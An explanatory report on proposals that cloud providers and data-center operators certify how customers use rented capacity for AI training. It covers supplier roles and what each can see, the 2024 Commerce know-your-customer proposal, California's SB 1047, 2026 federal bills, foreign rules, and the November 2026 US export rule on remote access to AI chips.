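# Certification by cloud providers and data-center operators of their customers' AI training

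## Who is involved in a rented training run, and what each party knows

Companies that develop large AI models often train them on computers that belong to someone else. The developer knows what it is training, while the owner of the machines, or of the building around them, knows how much capacity it supplied, to which customer and when. Since 2023, researchers and governments have looked to these suppliers for information about AI development that does not depend on the developer's word. Laws and draft rules have mostly required suppliers to identify customers, report certain uses or obtain licences. Proposals for a provider certificate go further by having an officer of the supplier sign a statement about how customers used its capacity. The officer would face penalties for knowingly signing a false statement.

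A compute provider is any company that supplies computing capacity ("compute") for others' AI work, whether a large cloud company or a specialist that rents out AI chips and little else.

### Training runs and operations

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In a training run, a program feeds the model text or other data, measures how far off its predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this for weeks or months. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition, and each multiplication or addition is called an operation, or FLOP (short for floating-point operation). AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are chips that carry out huge numbers of operations in parallel. Developers link thousands of them into a cluster in a data center.

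Operations give regulators a more consistent unit than chips or dollars, because ten thousand chips from 2022 do far less work in a month than ten thousand from 2026, and prices change. The number of operations is also a rough guide to what regulators care about. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expects new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, to appear first in models trained with a great deal of computing. A provider can also estimate the number without opening the customer's files. It bills by the chip-hour, as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out, and chip-hours can be converted into operations.

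A compute threshold is a quantity of computing above which a duty applies. The best-known example, from Executive Order 14110, is 10²⁶ operations in a single run. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In early 2024 Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the leading model, for 90 days to reach that total. Capacity has grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile last updated in November 2026, estimates that one Texas campus can perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a number format that trades precision for speed. The campus would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 14 hours at full speed, or in less than two days at a third of that speed. A rule has to state whether its threshold refers to total operations, which measure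 the size of a run, or operations per second, which measure the capacity of the hardware.

Neither figure shows what the operations were for. The same accelerators can train a new model, refine an existing one or answer users' questions (inference). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and an estimated third or less to serving customers. Anthropic disclosed that split in the prospectus for its stock offering, and a supplier's invoice for chip-hours would not contain it.

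### The layers of supply

The colocation operator, at the bottom of the supply chain, provides the building, power, cooling and network connections for computers that its tenants own or control. The chip owner buys the accelerators. A cloud company rents machines to customers, usually as Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), meaning raw computing, storage and networking on which the customer runs software it chooses. The biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, serve every kind of business, while specialist AI clouds concentrate on accelerators. A reseller buys capacity from a cloud company and sells it on under its own accounts, so the cloud company's customer is the reseller, not the firm doing the training. The developer, at the top of the chain, trains the model. One company can fill several of these roles at once.

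The Abilene campus shows the usual split between landlord, cloud provider and AI developer. According to Baxtel, a data-center directory, the firm Crusoe built eight buildings there and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI. Oracle also owns the chips, which Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to about a million H100s. When the first phase went live, Crusoe (2025) announced that the site was already running training and inference. OpenAI therefore knows which model is in training. Oracle knows which racks OpenAI holds and for how long. Crusoe, as landlord, can know how much electricity the buildings draw, but it cannot identify the model from that.

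Lake Mariner, a former coal plant site in western New York, has an extra layer of companies. TeraWulf, which began in bitcoin mining, operates the site and leases space to Fluidstack, a specialist AI cloud. *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), an announcement by Fluidstack's law firm, Cooley, describes three ten-year colocation leases for more than 360 megawatts, with Google guaranteeing $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* relays reports that the buildings house Google's TPUs for Anthropic. A law requiring "the compute provider" to certify this workload would have to specify whether this meant Google, Fluidstack or both, and whether TeraWulf had any duties.

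Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 from SpaceX, which owns the Nvidia chips it supplies, according to the prospectus cited in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's own software assigns jobs to the clouds, so each supplier sees only its share of the work. Some suppliers are also very new. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a six-year contract with Volta, which has no record of customer checks for a regulator to examine.

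Developers have also begun to lease data-center space without going through a cloud company. Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf* describes a deal worth about $19 billion for space at TeraWulf's campus in Hawesville, Kentucky. Under a wider programme, Anthropic Direct, outside partners secure the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic pays rent. When a developer leases the space and controls the machines in it, the only outside party left is the landlord, which knows less about the training run than any other party.

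Sometimes the developer and the compute provider are the same company. Google trains models in its own data centers. Microsoft took over two buildings that Oracle and OpenAI had planned to use beside OpenAI's campus in Abilene, and Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* lists Microsoft as both owner and user. Heim and colleagues would still treat such a company as a compute provider, because otherwise a developer could escape every duty by calling its usage internal. But a certificate from the firm that trained the model adds little independent evidence. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protection and direct inspection.

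A provider that owns part of a developer is also less independent of it, even if the two are separate companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Both provider and developer gain from fast progress in AI, and Heim and colleagues believe this gives them unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

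### Who sees what

The developer can see everything about its own run. Heim and colleagues sorted the information available to the compute provider into five categories, drawing on interviews with six commercial providers and on published privacy policies. The table uses these categories. Its column on colocation operators is an inference from what those companies sell.

| Information | Does the compute provider collect it? | Does a colocation operator see it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
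|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity: names, addresses, payment details, locations of log-in | Yes, routinely | For its own tenant only | Yes, much of it |
| Hardware and hours billed: type and number of chips, time in use | Yes, routinely, for billing | No, if it bills for space and power | Very hard or impossible |
| Power and network traffic: electricity drawn, data moving between machines | Yes, routinely, to keep the service healthy | Power, but not traffic inside the tenant's cluster | Partly, by running the job differently and losing performance |
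| Chip utilization: how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are | Some providers do | No | Partly, again at a cost in performance |
| Code and data: programs, training data, settings | No | No | Unclear, since the provider has nothing of its own to compare |

The provider has better evidence of how much computing a customer uses than of who the customer is or what the computing is for. A customer can open an account under a false name or through a shell company, but it can't easily use 50,000 chips while the billing system records only 5,000. Training and inference produce different power and traffic patterns, so a provider can try to infer the kind of job from them (workload classification), but a customer willing to waste some capacity can blur the patterns.

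Chip utilization would help most, but providers may not have it for the biggest AI customers. These customers usually have machines to themselves. If they rent them "bare metal", they run all the software on the machines and the provider controls only the surrounding network, so readings from inside the machines are hard to get. The six interviews date from late 2023 and early 2024, and contracts for today's largest clusters may let the provider see more or less than those interviewees did.

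Cloud contracts generally bar the provider from looking at a customer's code and data without permission, except to maintain the service or when the law requires it. Confidential computing could eventually let a customer prove one fact about a training run, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else. It uses hardware that shields a job from the machine's owner and can issue signed statements about what ran. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this at production scale.

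Even the less revealing information in the table is sensitive. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers, which are also its competitors, might learn about its compute needs and use that knowledge in their own strategies. A duty to analyse customers' usage more closely would give those suppliers a legal reason to learn more.

### From know-your-customer to four roles

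The proposal to give cloud companies duties like those of banks came partly from Microsoft, itself a cloud company. In 2023 its president, Brad Smith, called for AI oversight modeled on know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a bank to establish who a client is before opening an account. Egan and Heim turned the suggestion into a scheme that October. They pointed out that the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and no US rule required the cloud company to verify who was renting them.

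Egan and Heim recommended that the US government set up a scheme in which providers would check and keep records on customers above a threshold of total operations, look for fraud, and report customers who matched the government's high-risk profiles. They preferred this to a ban on remote access. They argued that a provider can limit or switch off a rented chip at any time, while an exported chip is permanently out of reach. A ban might also send customers to foreign clouds, where the US couldn't see what they were doing. Their own scheme could also drive customers abroad, so they wanted other countries to adopt it.

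Heim and a larger group widened the idea in March 2024. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives compute providers four roles.

As *securers*, providers protect models and data from theft. They already use guards, access controls and firewalls, which can stop opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not government-backed hackers. As *record keepers*, they retain information about customers and usage so that, after an accident or a crime, investigators can trace who trained what. Providers already keep much of this information for billing.

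As *verifiers*, providers check what customers claim. A developer might declare that it used its chips for several small models rather than one large one, and the provider would test whether the usage data fit that claim. The group judged that providers could feasibly verify a customer's identity, the amount of compute used and probably the broad type of a large job, but not the details of code or data. As *enforcers*, providers deny or limit access for customers that break the rules. They routinely cut off accounts, but they could block a particular model only if they knew which model was running.

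The first and third roles are in tension because a provider that thoroughly shields its customers' work, even from its own staff, has less information for checking the customers' claims. The paper leaves this problem for further research and describes itself as a conceptual model, not a finished policy.

### Record, identification, report and certificate

A provider's certificate would rest mostly on the work of the record keeper and the verifier, but certifying is a separate duty from both. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 accelerators for four months. A record-keeping duty requires the provider to retain the invoices and usage logs, even if nobody outside the company ever reads them. An identification duty requires it to establish who the developer is and who ultimately owns or controls it (its beneficial owner). The provider could fully meet that duty without knowing what the developer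 was using the chips for.

A reporting duty requires the provider to tell a government who the customer is, how much capacity it is using, and on what dates. Heim and colleagues treat reporting as separate from the four roles they describe. In many cases, they would have the provider keep its records and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. They would use automatic reports for cases like a very large training run. With a certificate, a named officer vouches for the information and accepts a penalty if they knew it was false.

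An unsigned report could contain the same figures as the certificate, but signing makes an officer personally answerable if they are false. A company can blame an inaccurate report on a failed process. An officer who has signed has a personal reason to ask how the staff counted the hours, which accounts they left out and whether two customers are really one, and to want the answers in writing. American chief executives and finance chiefs have signed for their companies' financial reports on this principle since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

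An officer of the provider can also certify that no customer crossed the threshold. Under a reporting duty alone, when a provider reports nothing, it may be because no customer crossed the threshold or because nobody checked. The certificate makes an explicit claim, which can be false.

An officer who avoids learning about a job cannot knowingly misdescribe it, so a penalty for knowing falsehood would not apply. A duty to make reasonable inquiries before signing would partly fix this, but it would not give the officer access to the customer's code. An honest officer can vouch for the chips and hours used, based on the provider's own records, and for the customer's identity after proper checks. For the job's purpose, the officer can only infer it from usage data or repeat what the customer declared, and would have to state which in the certificate.

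## Duties placed on providers by US bills and proposed rules since 2021

No law yet requires an executive of a compute provider or colocation operator to certify what customers trained on its machines. Two American proposals from 2024 came closest. In January, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs, but it has not issued a final version. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to question their biggest customers and keep records on them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The rule that binds providers today is an export control on remote access to AI chips, which requires licences rather than certificates and has been in force since November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule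 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone drafting a provider certificate would probably start from the definitions in the two 2024 proposals.

### The executive orders of 2021 and 2023

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended, to address hacking rather than AI. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, sometimes through resellers that kept no record of their customers, and moving on before investigators could obtain anything useful. The order directed the Commerce Department to write know-your-customer and record-keeping rules for US providers that do business with foreigners (Hayes, Tremaine et al., *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*, 2021). Commerce asked for public comments that September and received 21. Most commenters expected the rules to be a burden, and some thought that competent hackers would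 get past any identity check.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring providers to report when a foreign person uses their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to people who rent American computing services from foreign resellers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, combined the two orders in one draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). BIS published the draft on January 29, with comments due by April 29. It expected to give providers about a year to comply once it published a final rule.

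### Which providers and customers the Commerce proposal covers

The proposal would apply to any US person or company that offers Infrastructure as a Service, including free trials and bare-metal servers. A US reseller would also be a provider, although it could adopt the identity program of the company whose capacity it resells. BIS left out the foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies, as several commenters had asked.

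Colocation operators are mostly not covered by BIS's reporting requirement. In one of BIS's worked examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on computers in a third company's building. The American company must report the run, and BIS assigns the building's owner no duty. On this reading, Oracle would be the provider at the Abilene campus, and Crusoe would have no duty to report just because it leases out the buildings.

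The proposed rule would apply only to foreign customers. If a provider establishes that a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, none of the duties applies to that account. Oracle, for example, would have nothing to report about OpenAI. The rule would therefore not cover training runs that American developers carry out on American clouds, including many of the largest runs in the world.

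The draft defines a US person as a citizen or permanent resident, anyone located in the United States, or any entity organized under US law. A foreign company could therefore rent through a Delaware subsidiary, which would count as a US person. The check on beneficial owners would catch some of these arrangements. BIS defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns at least 25% of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. A foreign parent with thousands of small shareholders might have no individual who owns 25%, and whether the check caught its subsidiary would then depend on the meaning of "substantial control", on which BIS invited comments.

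### The identity program and its annual certificate

Each provider would have to write and follow a Customer Identification Program (CIP). It would collect every prospective foreign customer's name, address, means and source of payment, contact details, beneficial owners' names and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would have to verify the customer and its owners before opening the account, but BIS largely left the method to the provider, as long as the provider could form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The provider would also need written procedures for when to refuse, restrict or close the accounts of customers it could not verify. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

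The provider would then certify this program to Commerce and renew the certification every year. The form includes the number of customers, a list of all foreign resellers, and details of every foreign account whose holder the provider has failed to verify, including the date it will cut the account off. For AI, the form covers the provider's procedures for recognizing that a foreign person is buying capacity to train a large model and the tools it uses to detect such training.

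The provider attests to much less than it describes. In its first filing, it attests that its written customer identification program (CIP) "meets the standards enumerated in § 7.302", the section with the minimum requirements. Every year after that, it attests that it has "[r]eviewed its CIP since the date of the last certification", updated the program for new services and new threats, and "[e]nsured its CIP complies with this subpart". It also attests that it counted the cases in which it could not verify a customer and recorded how each one ended. These statements are all about the provider's own procedures, so a provider could truthfully make them all in a year when a foreign customer trained a dangerous model on its chips.

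The form has to give the name and title of a "Primary Contact" who manages the identity program, but BIS did not require an executive to sign it. The contact could be a compliance manager several levels below the chief executive. Senior management has a required role only if the provider seeks an exemption. A provider would be exempt from the identity program and the annual certificate if it set up a program to deter abuse of its services and the Secretary of Commerce found that program good enough. The board, a board committee or a designated senior manager would have to approve the deterrence program and help oversee it. An exempt provider would still have to report AI training.

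### Responsibility for foreign resellers

A US cloud provider that sells through foreign resellers would be responsible for their identity checks as well as its own. Each reseller would need a written identity-check program that met the same minimum standards as the provider's. The provider would have to file certification forms for all its foreign resellers each year, and give Commerce any reseller's program within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

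A reseller's written program is a weaker basis for a certificate than the provider's own accounts. The US provider can read the program and ask questions about it, but it has no dealings with the reseller's customers and may never see their documents. Its leverage over the reseller is that it can stop supplying capacity. The signer of a provider certificate would face the same difficulty whenever a developer gets its computing capacity through a reseller.

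### The report on foreign customers' training runs

The proposal's section on large AI models comes closest to a provider certificate. A provider would have to file a report once it had "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of such a model.

BIS took its definition of knowledge from export-control law. The definition includes awareness that something is highly probable, and investigators may infer that awareness from the way a person disregarded or avoided the facts. Applied to provider certificates, it would partly address the problem of officers who avoid finding out what customers are doing. For example, a provider with a foreign customer using tens of thousands of linked accelerators could not safely avoid asking what they were for.

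BIS left open what size of model would trigger a report. It planned to publish technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed. Tim Fist, then at the think tank CNAS, observed that the only figure in the draft was "at least tens of billions of parameters" (roughly what the previous section called weights). Many ordinary models had that many by 2024. The interim figures in Executive Order 14110 would have been far more selective, covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Fist 2024) urged Commerce to clarify whether those figures would apply. Without that clarification, providers could not tell which customers to watch.

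In one of the worked examples, a US company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own computing services. The investor would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits to train a large model of the relevant kind. In another, a training run does not meet the technical conditions at first, but later changes cause it to meet them. The transaction would become reportable at that point, so a provider could not rely on what it learned when it signed the contract.

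In the report, the provider would repeat the customer's identity details, including the ultimate beneficial owner, and describe the training run. The description would include the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and training practices, including which accelerators the customer uses. The provider would also describe how the developer protects the finished model's weights, and list any security incidents in the previous four years in which someone gained unauthorized access to weights or source code.

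A provider could estimate the number of operations from its billing records, and it knows which chips it supplied. It would know little about the developer's security history without asking, and it has few ways to check the answer. Fist raised another objection to the item on training practices: a French AI lab may not want an American cloud company, often a direct competitor, tracking the models it develops.

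Whoever files the report must certify that it is "true, correct, and complete". Unlike the annual certificate, this one covers a particular customer's training run, including its dates and number of operations. It still falls short of a provider certificate, partly because an employee of any rank could file it and partly because a provider with no large foreign customers would file nothing. Commerce would then have no signed statement from that provider that nobody had exceeded the threshold.

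The provider would also often be certifying a forecast, because the report is due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider's learning of it, when the training would hardly have begun. The provider would have to correct a report that was inaccurate when filed, but the draft doesn't routinely require it to send in the final number of operations, so Commerce would have to ask for that number.

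| Filing with Commerce | Deadline | What the provider vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| First certification of the identity program | For a new provider, before it serves any foreign customer | The written program meets the minimum standards |
| Annual certification | In the last 60 days of the year after the previous filing | The provider reviewed, updated and complied with the program, and tracked failed identity checks |
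| Forms for foreign resellers | Yearly, in the same 60-day window | Each reseller's identity program |
| Report of a foreign customer's large training run | 15 days after the transaction, or after the provider learns of it | The report is true, correct and complete |
| Report that began with a foreign reseller | 15 days for the reseller to inform the provider, and 30 days from the transaction for the provider to inform Commerce | The same |
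| Correction of an inaccurate report | 15 days after the provider learns of the error | The same |
| Answers to Commerce's further questions | 15 days after the request | The same |

The penalties come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. A false or misleading certification would itself be a violation. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A person who willfully broke the rule could face a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, and the general federal law against false statements to the government carries up to five years in prison. Individuals could therefore be prosecuted even though BIS did not specify which officer must sign, but prosecutors would first have to establish who in the company knew what.

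### The proposal since January 2025

President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the instruction on which BIS had based the training report, but his own 2021 order remained in force. The draft's formal statement of authority had cited the 2021 order and an earlier one on technology supply chains, but not Biden's. Commerce could probably still finalize the identity program and the annual certificate on that basis. It also has some legal support for the reseller provisions, because the 2021 order covers foreigners who sublease computing as well as those who lease it directly.

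The requirement to report training would be much harder to defend. The 2021 order covers identifying foreign customers, keeping records on them and restricting accounts that hackers abuse. Requiring providers to report how many operations a customer will use to train a model goes well beyond that, and Commerce would probably need a new order or a statute to do it.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have withdrawn the rule. Until Commerce issues a final version, providers do not have to supply certificates or training reports under this proposal.

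### California's SB 1047

California's bill, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered American customers too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), described duties for both developers of powerful models and "those providing the computing power to train such models".

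The version of the bill that reached the governor defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that were connected by data-center networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, had a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and could be used to train AI. Executive Order 14110 used nearly the same terms. A cluster of the minimum size, running at full capacity, would need a million seconds, or just under 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. That amount of computation, together with a training cost of more than $100 million, was the bill's main threshold for a "covered model". The Abilene campus has about twenty times the minimum capacity.

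The operator of such a cluster would have had to examine only customers using enough computing to train a covered model. It would have had to obtain each such customer's identity, contact details, means and source of payment, and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would also have had to log the IP addresses and times of the customer's access. If the same customer came back for another job of that size, the operator would have had to validate the information and repeat the assessment. It would have had to keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request.

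The bill required operators to have written policies for assessing a customer's intentions and to carry them out, but it did not specify how to make the assessment. An operator that asked the customer, was told the chips were for inference, and filed the answer might well have complied.

An April draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) required the operator to assess whether a customer intended to use the cluster to "deploy" a covered model. Later that year, the Legislature replaced "deploy" with "train". The operator had some chance of checking for training against its own power and network data.

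Operators also had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models. The California Assembly committee analysis *SB 1047* treated this as part of the bill's "know your customer" requirements. In practice, this power is stronger than anything in an identity check, and a provider can use it without understanding the workload, by cutting off the machines. The operator provisions required the capability but did not state when an operator had to use it.

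SB 1047 required the developer to sign the certificate of compliance. In the early drafts, the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied. The certificate would have gone to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. The cluster operator only had to adopt written policies and follow them. The signer was the person best placed to know what the company had trained, but the state had to rely on the word of the party it was regulating. The state would have seen the operator's records only if the Attorney General asked for them.

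Amendments in August 2024 replaced the perjury provision with civil penalties. By then the California Legislature had also dropped the certificate to the new division, and the developer was to send a statement of compliance to the Attorney General instead. An operator that broke its own duties faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. Those sums are small next to a cloud contract worth billions, and the bill set no personal penalty for an operator's executives.

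Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His message, reprinted in thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, mentions the duties on suppliers of computing power, but he mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. A provider certificate with a compute threshold is open to the same criticism, because an officer could truthfully sign it while a customer trained a harmful model below the threshold.

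A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires frontier model developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies, and it protects whistleblowers. The legislature left out the earlier bill's duties on cluster operators, so a compute provider has obligations under SB 53 only if it develops frontier models itself.

### Federal bills and White House commitments in 2026

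On September 3, 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced a bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. MeriTalk reported that the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency. The bill has not become law.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would apply to any person or entity that develops or deploys a superintelligent system. Google and Microsoft, which build models as well as renting out computers, would have to obey it as developers. A company that only rents out chips does not develop or deploy anything in the ordinary sense of those words. It would also have no way of recognizing a superintelligent system, because the Act defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as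 matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and electricity use and chip-hours do not show that.

Suppliers might matter more to the pause. If Congress ordered developers to stop, the new agency would need a way to detect those that continued, and large clusters running at full load would be an obvious place to look. But that would take a further rule requiring suppliers to report or certify, because neither a ban on building superintelligence nor a pause in development imposes that duty by itself.

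Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. The bill, which went to the Senate's commerce committee, would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed safeguards against the dangers of AI. It is more drastic for data-center operators than any reporting rule, but it would produce no information about what customers do in existing data centers.

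The White House has used voluntary commitments. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, named six companies that had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The list omits Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which together supply much of the computing that Anthropic and OpenAI rent. It also omits specialist suppliers such as Crusoe, Fluidstack and CoreWeave.

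The list includes some compute providers, since Google and SpaceX both rent capacity to Anthropic. It is unclear whether their auditors will examine what outside customers do with rented chips, and the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. An audit limited to how Google tests its own models would reveal nothing new about Google's customers.

### The EU, Britain and China

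When Commerce published its proposal, America's allies had announced no similar duty to identify cloud customers, according to *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Crowell. Under the AI Act, which the European Union has since adopted, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Act defines a provider as the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, so the company that rented out the machines has no duty to notify anyone.

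The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies and data-center operators to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. Separate EU rules require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use each year. These reports give European authorities some of the information that would go into a colocation operator's certificate, but an annual total for a building does not show which tenant used the power or whether anyone used it to train a model.

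Britain has no dedicated AI statute. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to bring large data centers under cybersecurity regulation. The bill is not aimed at customers' training runs.

China's Cybersecurity Law goes further on identity than Commerce's proposal, which would exempt domestic users. It requires network operators to obtain the real identities of users, including domestic ones, before providing services such as internet access. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services require companies that offer certain models to the public to complete security assessments and filings, but no known Chinese rule requires a data-center executive to certify the training of those models.

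## The November 2026 US export rule on remote access to AI chips

US export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. For most of the cloud industry's history, it did not cover renting out a computer that stayed in place. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as a path of least resistance for companies that cannot import the chips.

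### Attempts to close the gap before November 2026

BIS first targeted the owners of the chips. Since November 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a company headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo, even for use in a third country. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider with a data center abroad. The requirement did not cover a Malaysian cloud company that owned its chips and had Chinese tenants.

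The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have gone further. It sorted countries into three tiers for chip licences, and its drafters also wanted to limit China's use of offshore data centers, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) explains. In certain transactions, the buyer would have had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside 18 listed places, mostly US allies. According to an alert on JD Supra, that promise also covered renting the chips out as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). For orders equivalent to roughly 16,000 H100s or more, BIS would have received the certificate before the first shipment. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

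In a policy statement on remote training that same month, BIS warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a data center would use their chips to train a model for a company based in China or another embargoed country, and knew the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This approach depended on the model's purpose, which is the fact a compute provider is least able to see.

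A year later, some suppliers were unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied after the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that it did. The guidance also allowed bona fide data-center operators to keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

### What triggers the licence requirement

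BIS released the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which means it binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the main control, section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies a "significant volume" of computing to certain customers. Those customers are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the regulations' list of arms-embargoed countries. The list has more than 20 entries, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides applications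 case by case.

The licence requirement applies to the chips, and BIS did not declare that renting out a computer is an export. Wiley's lawyers read the rule as narrowing the old position without overturning it. The rule does not appear to cover chips that an American cloud company buys and runs in the United States, because nobody exports or transfers them abroad. The identity checks proposed in 2024 would have applied to a Chinese company renting computing power in Virginia, but they are not in force.

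The seller of the chips may need a licence first. The data-center operator may need one later, because export law can treat a change in an item's use or user as a transfer even if the item never moves. Suppose an operator in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for a local bank. The bank leaves, and the operator rents 1,000 of the chips to a company in Shenzhen. The operator now needs a licence, and according to Morrison Foerster this holds whether or not it took part in the original sale. Export law often exempts foreign products with little American content, but this control has no such exemption, so the operator needs a licence even if the chips are a small part of a server built abroad.

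"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in BIS's 2024 proposal, so a company that avoids finding out can still be treated as knowing. A seller's knowledge is judged at the time of the transaction. If the operator had no Chinese tenants then and there were no warning signs, the arrival of a Chinese tenant two years later does not make the seller liable.

The headquarters test is simpler than the 2024 proposal's search for an individual who owns at least 25% of the customer. A Delaware or Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts as Chinese, however widely the parent's shares are held. But a company can move its headquarters. BIS also expects operators and exporters to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. An operator might therefore find that Chinese investors own a Singapore-based customer and still be unsure whether a licence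 is needed.

### The threshold in chips and in operations

A significant volume of computing is more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). The regulations define a chip's TPP by this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second. Each step contains two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so the TPP is the same. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives roughly 760 chips. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so around 330 of them would reach the same total.

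That is a small cluster by current standards. The Abilene campus, at about a million H100 equivalents, has some 1,300 times the capacity.

The count covers a single data center or several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. An operator cannot avoid the requirement by placing 400 of a customer's H100s in one building and 400 in the next if the buildings work as one system. But a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, and each operator would count only its own 700, which is below the threshold.

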